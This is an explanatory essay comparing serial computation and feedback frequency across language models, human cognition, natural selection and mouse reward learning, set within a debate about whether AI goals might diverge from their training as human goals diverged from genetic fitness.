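The difference between 4,490 and 1,954 comes entirely from the definitions, since the model performs the same calculations under either one. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that a company that keeps a model's design secret report the model's depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, calculated in the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist has made a similar comparison, saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

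Even a consistent method of counting serial steps can overstate how much serial reasoning a network can do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs two long rescaling operations in each of its 61 layers. Each operation adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200, but works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues consider the model's high count a flaw in their definition, because these steps could not carry out any significant reasoning.

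By one estimate, no open model that reasons in words has a depth above 17,000, and depth will double only every three to four years if models keep their present design. Developers have increased serial computation mainly by letting models write more. The number of serial steps in ordinary language models therefore varies mostly with the number of tokens written, which is multiplied by a slowly changing depth.

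### Estimates for the brain

Estimates of the depth of a human thought start from timing, because nobody has a circuit diagram from which to calculate it. In the 1980s the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued that quick mental tasks can involve only about a hundred steps in sequence. Feldman (1986) notes in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* that people react within a few hundred milliseconds in a wide range of tasks, about 100 times as long as a neuron takes to switch. The AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for comparable tasks, according to *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*. Feldman concluded that the brain cannot work like a conventional computer, which follows stored instructions one by one, and must do much of its work in parallel.

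If 100 steps take about 300 milliseconds, a brain can fit roughly 300 steps into a second. This is an upper limit on chains of neurons, assuming that one neuron switching is the smallest step worth counting. We can't infer from it how many steps a given thought needs.

A larger unit is the cognitive cycle, in which a person takes in a situation, selects a response and begins to carry it out. A 300-millisecond reaction contains at least one cycle, so at least three fit into a second. Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) cite evidence that in tasks such as recognizing a face, a neuron may provide most of its information about the image within a few tens of milliseconds. If a cycle includes recognition that takes at least 30 milliseconds, no more than about 33 cycles fit into a second. This range of 3 to 33 cycles per second is inferred from the speed of reactions and single neurons, and neither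 kind of evidence identifies where one cycle ends and the next begins. One estimate for evolution assumes two brain updates per second, which is slightly below this range.

Zheng and Meister measured behaviour instead, and found that people process about 10 bits per second. A skilled typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, then solve it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Across a dozen activities, the rates range from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects.

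The figure depends on which differences in behaviour are counted. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei considers the findings for conscious tasks "airtight" but says that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025).

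Bits per second also differ from steps per second. In one second, a person who answers ten yes-or-no questions and a person who makes one choice among 1,024 options both process 10 bits. The rate cannot be a count of neural operations either, because Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cortical neuron firing a few times a second transmits about 10 bits per second.

Their review gives a good reason to count human thought as serial. The eyes and ears process around a billion bits per second in parallel, but when two tasks compete for attention, people have to delay the second. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time.

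The figure of 10 bits per second also does not measure information per feedback event. Someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in about 30 billion bits. Lifetime learning could gain that much information from the world, whereas the feedback to natural selection from such a life is little more than the number of descendants it produced.

### From human seconds to written tokens

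A 2026 study from Redwood Research makes it possible to compare human thought with written reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 language models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions without letting them write any reasoning before answering. They then estimated the difficulty at which each model would succeed half the time.

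The researchers measured the difficulty of each question in two ways. The first was the average time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, paper and pencil. For some questions they had records or ran small trials, and for the rest they used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7, which had been shown examples of human times. The second was the length of the reasoning that o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, wrote in the shortest successful attempt out of eight.

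GPT-5.5 reached its limit at questions that take people about three minutes, or that take o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. Dividing one by the other gives an exchange rate:

1,500 tokens / 180 seconds ≈ 8 tokens per human second

At this rate, an hour of human work corresponds to about 30,000 tokens. The calculation leaves out the speed of o3-mini's hardware, as a serial scale requires.

The rate is rough. It divides one fitted limit by another, and the two curves may not describe the same questions. Taking the shortest of eight attempts lowers the number of tokens, and a more verbose model would raise it. The rate also seems to change with the length of the task. According to Ward and colleagues, the limit in human time has doubled every 373 days since 2019 and the limit in tokens every 437 days. If both trends held, the rate at GPT-2's limit, where questions take people only a second or two,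 would have been about 16 tokens per human second. Both trends are very uncertain, but there is little reason to expect the same rate for a task that takes a person a month.

The exchange rate mainly measures how much o3-mini writes to solve a problem that takes a person a certain time. It does not imply that a brain performs eight operations a second, or that a token corresponds to an eighth of a second of neural activity. The number of written steps is only loosely tied to the task. On questions with a one-token answer, GPT-5.5 could do in a single forward pass what took o3-mini a long chain of thought.

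### How coarse a step should be

The main objection to any serial scale is that the count depends on how coarsely one draws a step. Consider one second of human thought and the eight tokens that correspond to it, and suppose that a model with the dimensions of Gemma 3 1B writes those tokens:

| Unit | Brain, one second | Model, eight tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive cycles or tokens | 3 to 33 | 8 |
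| Neuron switches or layers | About 300 | 208 |
| Gates | No estimate | About 16,000 to 36,000 |

The counts in the middle row are close only because the model has 26 layers. Gemma 3 27B has 62 and would go through 496 over the same 8 tokens. There is also no evidence that a layer accomplishes as much as a neuron does by switching. Someone could favor the brain by comparing 300 neuron switches with 8 tokens, a ratio of nearly 40 to 1, or favor the model by comparing 36,000 gates with three cognitive cycles, a ratio of 12,000 to 1 in the other direction. The choice of unit alone can therefore shift the comparison by a factor of about 450,000. If the serial counts for evolution and AI differed only by the factor of 120 in the 2024 exchange, a change of unit could easily reverse their order.

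Comparisons within one kind of system are much safer. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens has about ten times as many serial steps as one of 1,000, whether one counts tokens, layers or gates. Different models of similar design also keep the same relative depths when the counting method changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand that Gemma 3 27B is 2.6 times as deep as Gemma 3 1B, and their program gives the same ratio, although its depth figures are more than a quarter higher.

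Ratios can also be unreliable for less conventional designs. Engels and colleagues calculated that DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people cannot read the states between its passes, and 1.1 times if they can. The model performs the same number of operations in both cases, so a depth-based comparison of serial computation should add up all the passes instead of stopping at each readable state.

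Of the three candidate measures, reasoning steps are the most exposed to this objection. Inner updates are easy to count in a network because training software applies them one at a time, and a model with frozen parameters makes none, however finely its work is divided. In a brain, connections change at many speeds at once, so the number of updates also depends on the unit chosen. Information per feedback event does not depend on step size, because a right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit whether it follows ten operations or ten billion.

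## Evolution: a billion learning steps between selection events

For evolution, the best-known estimate on any serial scale is a count of inner updates per feedback event. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a human generation lasts 20 years. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so

2 × 31.6 million × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

On these figures, a person's brain changes itself more than a billion times while natural selection completes one round.

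Both of Pope's inputs are estimates chosen to be on the low side, and the result is proportional to each. If the brain updates once per cognitive cycle, at 3 to 33 cycles a second, and a generation lasts 25 to 30 years, the count rises to between 2.4 billion and 31 billion. Leaving out eight hours of sleep a night lowers Pope's figure to about 840 million. Counting every change to every connection between neurons as a separate update would add many orders of magnitude, but mostly in parallel, because a brain adjusts huge numbers of connections at once. The serial count therefore stays between roughly one billion and thirty billion, a much narrower range than the factor of 450,000 that the choice of unit can introduce into a comparison of reasoning steps.

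"One round of selection" is also a simplification. People are born and die all the time, so selection on a whole population does not happen at regular intervals. For a single line of descent, though, a generation is a reasonable feedback interval, since genes pass from parent to child about that often.

### What selection can and cannot change

Selection can change the wiring a brain is born with, its learning rules and its innate rewards. Suppose someone eats a bitter berry, falls ill and avoids the plant from then on. Their memory of the berry is lost when they die, unless they have told somebody. But if people with a stronger inborn dislike of bitterness leave more surviving children, the genes for that dislike will spread.

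The genome would have little room for such memories anyway. It has about three billion base pairs, which can hold at most two bits each, or six billion bits in total. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) notes that the real content is probably far lower, because much of the sequence is partly random. At Zheng and Meister's rate, a person could absorb 30 billion bits in a century, five times the genome's maximum.

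Pope's estimate is part of an argument about AI. Some researchers expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that ends its good behaviour, and they cite the rapid rise of human abilities as a precedent. Pope's explanation for that rise is that whatever a generation learned used to be lost when it died, until culture allowed people to pass on a small part. If one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns survives, each generation passes on the product of more than 100,000 updates, and Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. This assumes that one brain update gathers at least as much useful information as one round of selection, and Pope thinks it probably gathers more.

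Pope argues that to repeat the human case for the same reasons, developers would have to build a learner whose training signal leaves out human values, give it billions of times as much optimization power as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Experiments with nested learning loops have used far smaller ratios. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's computation.

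To check whether a system accidentally recreates evolution's arrangement, Pope suggests looking for a part of it that updates its parameters about a billion times as often as the outer optimizer does. A language model that writes a long chain of thought would fail this test because its parameters stay fixed, however many reasoning steps it takes.

Critics argue that other animals also pass on more than genes, for instance when the young imitate their parents or beavers inherit a dam, so the step to human culture may have involved something other than a new channel between generations. Pope replies that these other channels are already roughly full, so they cannot carry a growing stock of knowledge. This disagreement is about why human abilities took off, and does not affect the estimate of a billion updates per generation.

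### A simulation of selection on a starting point

Learning can still affect which genes spread, even though the genes do not record what was learned. If survival depends on learning quickly, selection favours genes that make learning quicker, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) simulated this effect with small neural networks, whose starting parameters served as their genes. In each generation, the researchers trained the networks briefly by gradient descent and then scored them. The best networks passed on their starting parameters, with some random changes, but nothing they had learned.

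One task was to learn facts, such as that a canary can fly. Each network made 100 passes through the data, and selection ran for 4,000 generations. Before training, the evolved networks were no better at the task than their earliest ancestors, but they needed only 148 passes to master it, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. On a second task, balancing a pole, 2,000 generations of selection also failed to improve performance. The evolved networks kept the pole up for about five time steps out of a possible 1,000, compared with about seven for untrained networks.

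The speed-up on the first task took 4,000 × 100 = 400,000 passes of learning in a single line of descent. All of that learning was discarded, and each later network saved about 1,450 passes. Pope attributes the same kind of waste to evolution, but with a billion updates between selection events instead of 100 passes.

The journal's reviewers called the evidence incomplete. One wanted a comparison with networks that simply receive short bursts of training and random noise, to find out how much selection contributed. Another pointed out that earlier researchers had used nearly the same method, and suspected that selection had merely spread the networks' internal representations of the items apart, which would make almost any later learning easier. The simulation has a more basic limit as evidence about goals, because training and selection used the same task, so the networks could not learn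 something other than what selection favoured. Human brains learn from rewards such as sweetness and company, which are different from reproductive success.

### Fifty years or fifty thousand

In the 2024 exchange, one side counted the fifty years until a person's grandchildren are born, while the other counted the response time, the 10,000 to 300,000 years that selection needs to change a population. The response time comes from a standard approximation in population genetics.

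Imagine a new variant of a gene that leaves 1 + s copies in the next generation for every copy that the old variant leaves. The ratio of new copies to old ones then grows by a factor of 1 + s per generation, which for small s is about e^s. Everyone carries two copies of the gene, so a population of N people has 2N. The new variant begins as a single copy, at a ratio of about 1 to 2N. It has almost taken over when one old copy remains, at a ratio of about 2N to 1. The ratio must therefore grow by a factor of (2N)², and the number of generations t follows from

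e^(st) = (2N)², so t = (2/s) ln(2N)

With an advantage of 1% (s = 0.01) and a population of 10,000, t is 200 × 9.9, or about 2,000 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is 50,000 years, a thousand times the commenter's fifty. The variant's frequency changes little for most of this period. The variant needs about 770 generations to reach a tenth of the gene copies, then takes only 440 more, or 11,000 years, to reach nine-tenths. Removing the last old copies takes another 770 generations.

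The response time depends mainly on s. It falls to about 5,000 years with a 10% advantage and rises to 500,000 with a 0.1% advantage, whereas a population a hundred times as large lengthens it by less than half. For a population of 10,000, the range of 10,000 to 300,000 years corresponds to advantages between about 5% and 0.17%.

The formula describes only the variants that succeed. Chance eliminates most new mutations, even helpful ones, within a few generations, and a new mutation with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of taking over. The formula also leaves out the wait for the right mutation to appear. But it can overstate the time for traits such as height, which depend on many genes. Small changes in the frequency of variants that are already common can shift such a trait within a few generations.

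This matters for the standard example of human goals. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, less than three generations ago. If some people carry genes that make them want children for their own sake, selection has had only two or three rounds to favour them since then. Selection may not yet have had time to close the gap between what people want and what increases their genetic fitness.

### Population size as parallel computation

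Selection needs so many rounds partly because one life is a noisy measure of a variant's effect. Suppose that people have two children on average, with a variance of 2, as a simple model of births implies, and that a variant raises the average by 1%, to 2.02. The average over n carriers then has a typical error of √(2/n), which falls to 0.02, the size of the advantage, only when n reaches 5,000. The effective horizon for this variant is therefore at least 5,000 lives, and detecting the advantage with confidence would take several times as many.

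Those lives can happen at the same time. With one carrier at a time, the evidence would take 5,000 generations, or 125,000 years, to accumulate, but 5,000 carriers living at once supply it in one generation. In this sense, a large population is a parallel computer. Hledík and colleagues note that plant breeders and programmers who use evolutionary algorithms count population size as a use of resources, because it is the number of plants to grow or candidate solutions to test.

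Extra people do little to shorten the serial part. The ratio of new copies to old ones grows by only 1% per generation however many carriers there are, and the response time depends on N only through log N. Learning also runs in parallel across people. On Pope's figures, 10,000 people together make 12.6 trillion updates per generation, but the longest serial chain is still 1.26 billion updates, because one brain can't continue from where another stopped.

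### How much information one generation can add

In the 1950s the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out a limit on the speed of selection. As a review essay in *Inference* explains, a new gene can replace an old one only if its carriers more than replace themselves while carriers of the old gene die or leave fewer young. The number of young a species can produce therefore limits how fast the new gene can replace the old one.

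Others expressed the limit in bits. Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* imagines parents with 16 children, of whom only two survive to reproduce. Selection has picked one in eight, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. For mammals, Yudkowsky put the figure at about one bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection in the whole population. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* traces this step to a paper by R. P. Worden, but notes that a computer simulation seemed to contradict it. Worden had concluded in 1995 that the rate is typically a small fraction of a bit. In 1999 David MacKay calculated that sexual reproduction, which shuffles genes into new combinations, could raise it to around the square root of the genome's size, or 1,000 bits for a genome with a million relevant sites. Worden objected that MacKay had unrealistically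 assumed that each gene adds a fixed amount to fitness, regardless of the other genes.

Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit. They imagine evolution running many times from the same start, both with selection and without it. The information that selection has accumulated is the difference between the two sets of outcomes, in bits. If one site in the DNA would otherwise be equally likely to hold any of the four letters, and selection always produces the same one, that counts as two bits. The gain in one generation cannot exceed

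k × N × C

where N is the population size and k is 2 for sexual reproduction if selection acts on both parents, or 1 for asexual reproduction. C is the cost of selection, a measure of how much fitness varies:

C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g

Here x_g is the share of the population with genotype g, and w_g is that genotype's fitness divided by the average. If everyone is equally fit, C is zero. If half the population leaves no offspring because of its genes and the other half leaves twice the average, C is one bit. For 10,000 people who reproduce sexually, the limit is then 20,000 bits per generation instead of Yudkowsky's one bit.

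According to Hledík and colleagues, the earlier limits were much stricter because Kimura in 1961 and Worden after him left chance out of their calculations. A variant is certain to take over in a single generation only if its carriers alone reproduce, and selection then gains one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection shifts the odds of changes that might have happened by chance, and can gain up to N bits for the same cost. Much of the effect of strong selection is to change how fast a gene spreads, which doesn't affect the final outcome.

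They also simulated weak selection on 1,000 genes in a population of only 40. Each gene was barely more likely than chance to be in its better form, or 0.088 bits per gene, but together the genes maintained 88 bits. The variance in relative fitness was 0.0017. This supports the idea that selection can shape traits that depend on many genes without large differences in survival.

The limit assumes a constant population and standard models of reproduction, and real selection may stay far below it. It also includes every effect of selection on the population, useful or not. Still, it allows a rough comparison with learning. Dividing 20,000 bits among 10,000 people gives at most two bits per life, even in this extreme example where half the population fails to reproduce. By Pope's figures, the brain updates itself 1.26 billion times over a lifetime.

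### Whether people pursue genetic fitness

The argument that human goals diverge from genetic fitness rests on people's choices and feelings. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue with the AI researcher Jacob Cannell, the writer TekhneMakre observes that few men are very interested in donating sperm, although it could give them extra children with little effort. Many couples also avoid pregnancy when they could easily raise another child. TekhneMakre is revolted by the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of TekhneMakre, which a pure maximizer of genetic fitness would welcome.

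Birth rates are harder to interpret. One commenter on Cannell's essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* gives a world average of 2.3 children per woman, above the 2.1 needed for a stable population, but notes that many developed countries are below 2.1. In a 2022 survey, 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. The rest had or wanted children, but few people in rich countries have nearly as many as they could support.

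Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin*, argues that the link between human behaviour and fitness survived the start of farming and broke much later, when technologies such as contraception arrived too quickly for selection to respond. Kaj Sotala disputes this in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. People limited family size long before modern contraception, often by killing or neglecting infants. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children, and 54 of 141 births recorded among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Foragers prefer few small children because they have to carry them from camp to camp, while farmers prefer more children because they can put them to work. In Sotala's view, humans still weigh children against other desires according to their circumstances, as they evolved to do.

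These cases are weaker evidence of continuity than they seem. A forager who can carry only one infant may leave more surviving descendants by raising fewer children, so limiting births could have served fitness. A wealthy couple who stop at one child usually have no such constraint, so the same way of weighing desires can affect their fitness very differently.

Sotala argues more broadly that fitness was never a target. In Sotala's example, a breeder prefers pale moths and lets more of them mate. The gene variant for paleness goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the variant for darkness goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. Fitness here measures how strongly the breeder favoured pale moths, but it would be odd to say the breeder was aiming for fitness. Birds in the wild have a similar effect when they eat the more visible moths, and the favoured colour can change. Dark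 moths spread in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. Sotala therefore expects evolved minds to want the particular things selection favoured, such as caring for children, and most people do want those things.

A commenter replied that the colours favoured in nature are not arbitrary. A breeder chooses a colour and arranges the moths' survival to match, but in the wild the surroundings determine which colour survives, so survival and reproduction describe the target better than any one colour does. The commenter added that the argument about AI holds if old desires persist while their consequences change, and doesn't need new desires to appear from nowhere.

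Sotala accepted that weaker version of the argument and rejected only a stronger one, in which behaviour departs from the original goal until it is practically unrecognizable. The commenter thought the weaker version was sufficient warning. It is also sufficient for measuring goal divergence, because desires and fitness can diverge without any change in the desires.

Cannell argues that it is a mistake to judge individuals rather than the species, because evolution runs many experiments in parallel and in most species a large share of individuals never reproduce. There are about eight billion humans, over 10,000 times as many as Cannell would expect for a typical great ape. If intelligence regularly led species to abandon reproduction, we might find the ruins of earlier civilizations that had died out for that reason, but as far as Cannell knows there are none.

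TekhneMakre answers that selection promotes genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. A gene whose carriers have slightly more offspring than others will spread even if each copy slightly lowers everyone's fertility and this drives the species to extinction. A gene with the opposite effects will vanish, although it would have made the species more numerous. Cannell responds that selection also acts on larger groups, which limits such harmful genes. TekhneMakre agrees but considers selection on groups far weaker than selection among genes within a species.

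Population growth is also doubtful evidence because people develop technology for many purposes, and it gives them the power to feed and protect more people. TekhneMakre argues that we should look at what people do with this power. By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had stopped describing humans as misaligned with evolution, because evolution does not plan and has no goals to be aligned with. The other half of the argument remained, that a process selected hard for one thing and produced creatures that pursue another.

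Katja Grace widens the test further in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*. She argues that selection in its broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, ideas and tools, and that humanity has a decent chance of lasting for a very long time and spreading to other galaxies. Commenters objected that this was group selection under another name. One also pointed out that survival and expansion help with almost any goal, so a species can achieve them without sharing the "goal" of the process that made it. Another asked whether descendants who had replaced their DNA with some other technology would count as a success, and saw no right answer, because the history of selection includes no such case and doesn't determine how to extend the criterion to one.

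These writers disagree more about which test to apply than about how people behave. The gap is wide if the test is whether individuals do what would most increase their genes' share of the next generation. It is much narrower if the test is whether people still want and care for children, and it disappears if the test is population size. A serial scale could predict at most one of these results at a time.

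### One species as one data point

Even with an agreed test, humans would provide only one observation of whether selection produces creatures that want what it favours. Billions of people are not independent trials, because they inherited much the same reward circuits from the same ancestors, and contraception and wealth reached many of them within a few generations.

One case can refute a universal rule, but we can learn very little from it about how often goals diverge. If we start by treating every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and then observe one divergence in one trial, we can narrow the frequency only to between about 16% and 99%, with 95% confidence. The cases we can observe are also biased, as Cannell acknowledges, because a species that became too intelligent to reproduce would have died out and left no observers.

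Chimpanzees complicate the idea that the number of inner updates matters most. A chimpanzee generation also lasts around 25 years. If a chimpanzee's brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.6 billion updates between rounds of selection, slightly more than Pope's figure for humans. Yet chimpanzees do not use contraception or plan their families around a career. Something else must account for this difference in behaviour, and the obvious candidates are language, culture and the technology that came with them.

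All of those changed together in humans, along with diet, wealth and life expectancy. Pope adds that each person learns from scratch, so modern and ancient humans resemble two training runs on different data rather than one trained learner moved to a new environment. A researcher testing whether more inner updates per feedback event lead to greater goal divergence would need learners that differ in little besides that number, and there is no such pair in human history.

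## Lifetime learning: how often a brain gets feedback, and whether the clock matters

Within one lifetime, learning from reward is the outer process, and the inner process is whatever the brain does between rewards. The length of that interval depends on which feedback signal one counts, because a brain receives several kinds at once.

The most frequent feedback comes from the senses. Someone reaching for a cup expects to see and feel certain things along the way. A sensory prediction error is the difference between what they expect and what they see and feel. These errors can arise throughout the movement, whether or not it leads to anything good.

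Dopamine provides a rarer signal, which on the standard account is the error in the brain's predictions of reward. According to *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice*, this signal adjusts the connections from the cortex to the striatum, a deep brain structure essential for learning from reward. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* challenges the standard account. It describes experiments in which researchers artificially activated dopamine neurons while rats learned about sequences of events. If dopamine added value to whatever came before it, the earlier cues should have become valuable to the rats. Instead, the rats learned which event followed which.

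A reward usually comes well after the brain activity that led to it. But under the classic Hebbian rule, a connection grows stronger only if its input arrives at most 20 milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, according to *Heterosynaptic plasticity of the visuo-auditory projection requires cholecystokinin*. Many neuroscientists therefore think that a recently active connection keeps a temporary chemical mark, called an eligibility trace, which a later signal can turn into a lasting change.

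*Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* describes how one team measured an eligibility trace in the striatum of mice. They activated single connections for about a second, stimulated dopamine fibres after various delays, and repeated this 15 times to see whether the connections grew. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* reports that they grew only if the dopamine came about 0.3 to 2 seconds after the input. The behaviour of mice fits this window. In *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens*, rewards were effective if they came within about one second after a brief cue.

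A form of plasticity in the hippocampus, a region that handles places and memories of events, works over slightly longer delays. It depends on a plateau potential, a strong and prolonged change in a neuron's voltage. *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* describes how, in mice running on a treadmill, a single plateau can make a neuron respond to wherever the mouse was a few seconds before or after the plateau. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* (Cone and Shouval, 2021) models this with two eligibility traces, one for strengthening connections and one for weakening them, each lasting on the order of seconds.

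These windows limit how far back a reward can reach, but they do not determine how much an animal learns from each reward or whether that amount depends on the time since the previous reward.

### The same learning from a tenth of the rewards

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested this with thirsty mice. In each trial, a mouse heard a quarter-second tone, waited one second and received a drop of sugar water. One group waited about a minute between trials and completed 50 a day. Another waited about ten minutes and completed six a day. Both groups trained for roughly an hour a day. The researchers judged that a mouse had learned when it began to lick between the tone and the drop.

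If each pairing of tone and reward taught the same amount, the mice with 50 a day would have learned in far less time. In fact, they needed about 94 trials, and the mice with six a day needed about 8.8. Burke and colleagues then trained further groups with other pauses. Multiplying the number of trials by the interval between rewards gives the approximate training time:

| Pause between trials | Trials to learn | Approximate training time |
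|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 100 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 101 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 85 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 89 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

For the first four groups, the best-fitting line on a plot with two logarithmic axes corresponds to

trials to learn ≈ 7,500 × (seconds between rewards)^(−1.06)

The measured exponent was statistically indistinguishable from −1, the value at which training time would not depend on the interval.

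The rule failed at one hour, where the line predicts 1.3 trials and the mice took 3.6. They still learned in fewer trials than any other group, but they spent more than twice as long in training. The prediction was close to the minimum of one trial, and this group had only five mice, so the experiment does not show where between ten minutes and an hour the rule starts to fail.

Dopamine followed the same pattern as licking. A dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 36 trials in the one-minute group and 3.6 in the ten-minute group, in both cases before the mice began to lick. The rule also held for punishment. When the gap between electric shocks was three times as long, mice learned to freeze at the warning tone in a third as many trials.

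### Ruling out other explanations

Mice with longer pauses also get fewer rewards a day, spend more time in the training box per reward and hear fewer tones. Burke and colleagues trained four further groups to separate these differences from the interval itself. They compared how much each group's licking increased at the tone after about 40 trials:

| Group | Extra licks per second |
|---|---|
| One-minute pauses | 1.1 |
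| Ten-minute pauses | 3.7 |
| One-minute pauses, six trials a day | 0.9 |
| The same, plus 55 minutes a day in the box afterwards | 1.7 |
| Ten-minute pauses, with a different tone about every minute | 5.0 |
| Ten-minute pauses, with drops of chocolate milk in between | 4.0 |

Limiting mice to six trials a day did not speed up their learning, so the ten-minute group's advantage did not come from being less sated or from having more nights of sleep per reward. Extra time in the box made no significant difference either. It was meant to test whether long waits teach a mouse to expect nothing from the box itself, which would make the tone stand out. The distractor tones did not slow learning.

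The chocolate milk experiment tested whether learning speed depends on the time between rewards of any kind or only between rewards of the same kind. Mice received two unannounced drops of chocolate milk between consecutive sugar-water trials, which cut the average interval between rewards of any kind to about 200 seconds. The fitted line predicts that mice would need about 27 trials to learn at that interval, or 8.5 if only sugar water counts. They needed 12, so they mostly treated the two rewards separately, with some overlap between the two sweet liquids.

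In all these groups, every sugar-water tone led to a reward, so the interval between rewards was also the interval between those tones. Burke and colleagues separated the two intervals by rewarding only half the tones in a group with one-minute pauses. The tones came as often as before, but the rewards were about two minutes apart. Mice that learned did so after 45 rewards, about half as many as the fully rewarded mice needed. When only one tone in ten brought a reward, the dopamine response appeared after a median of five rewards, close to the four in the ten-minute group. Licking was a less sensitive measure, as two of the ten mice rewarded on half the tones never met the criterion for learning, although their dopamine responses to the tone developed normally.

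### Learning backwards from rewards

Burke's group had already built a model that predicts this rule. It is called ANCCR, for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. Most models of reward learning start from the cue and ask how often a reward follows. ANCCR starts from the reward and asks how often the cue came before it. It then converts one probability into the other with Bayes' rule:

p(reward | tone) = p(tone | reward) × p(reward) / p(tone)

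The model updates p(tone | reward) only when a reward arrives, moving the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new observation. It updates the overall rates of tones and rewards at every short time step dt, by a much smaller fraction α₀. The conversion makes sense only if all these estimates cover the same stretch of the past. Combining an association learned over an hour with rates measured over the last minute would be a mistake, because the world may have changed during that hour.

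This requirement fixes α. Let I be the interval between rewards. Over that interval, an old observation keeps (1 − α₀)^(I/dt) of its weight in the overall rates, and 1 − α of its weight in the association. Setting the two equal gives

α = 1 − (1 − α₀)^(I/dt) ≈ α₀ × I/dt

The approximation holds while α is small. If rewards are ten times as far apart, each one changes the association about ten times as much. After n rewards, the weight that remains on the starting estimate is

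(1 − α)^n = (1 − α₀)^(nI/dt)

Since nI is the total training time, the number of rewards drops out. This simplified form has no bend at an hour, so it does not explain why the slowest group needed 3.6 trials.

A standard temporal-difference model has a fixed learning rate, so removing nine rewards in ten should slow its learning greatly. Burke and colleagues also simulated a version that learns what to expect between trials. Long empty waits lower that expectation, which makes the tone more surprising and speeds up learning per trial. They tried 2,400 combinations of settings, but even the best one needed more total time when the pauses were longer. An older psychological model, in which an animal's internal response to a stimulus needs time to recover, failed in the same way.

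The temporal-difference model came much closer when the researchers made its learning rate grow with the interval between rewards. But the model updates at every moment, so it gives no reason for the learning rate to depend on that interval. Dopamine also dips when an expected reward fails to arrive, and when this dip develops during training is further evidence against the usual version. Temporal-difference models predict that the dip develops along with the response to the tone, or before it. In mice rewarded on half the trials, the response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, and the dip only after about 107.

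The experiments could have proved ANCCR wrong. Vijay Namboodiri, who co-wrote the study, told PsyPost (*Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*) that the team had expected the first ones to falsify its prediction. However, the same group built ANCCR and chose which settings to try for the competing models, so another temporal-difference model might still fit the results.

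### Rival accounts

The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* questions whether looking backwards sets ANCCR apart. Temporal-difference learning also has a "backward view", and it needs little memory, which has contributed to its success.

ANCCR's memory trace also needs explaining. In the version that best fits the mouse data, the trace of a tone fades over half the interval between rewards, or about five minutes in the ten-minute group. A chemical trace that lasts a second or two cannot account for this alone. Some evidence suggests that dopamine signals adapt to the pace of rewards. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, mice ran down a virtual hallway towards a reward, and their dopamine rose steadily as they ran only when the pauses between runs were short. But the study measured dopamine release, not how long a trace lasts.

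Another group explains the effect of spacing by the information a cue gives about when a reward will come. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, had already noted the known result that packing more rewarded trials into a given time does not shorten training. They define a cue's informativeness as a ratio, which in simple cases is the average interval between rewards divided by the wait from cue to reward. Harris and Gallistel (2026), in *Information, certainty, and learning*, trained 14 groups of rats with ratios from 1.5 to 300 and found that the ratio predicted how fast the rats learned.

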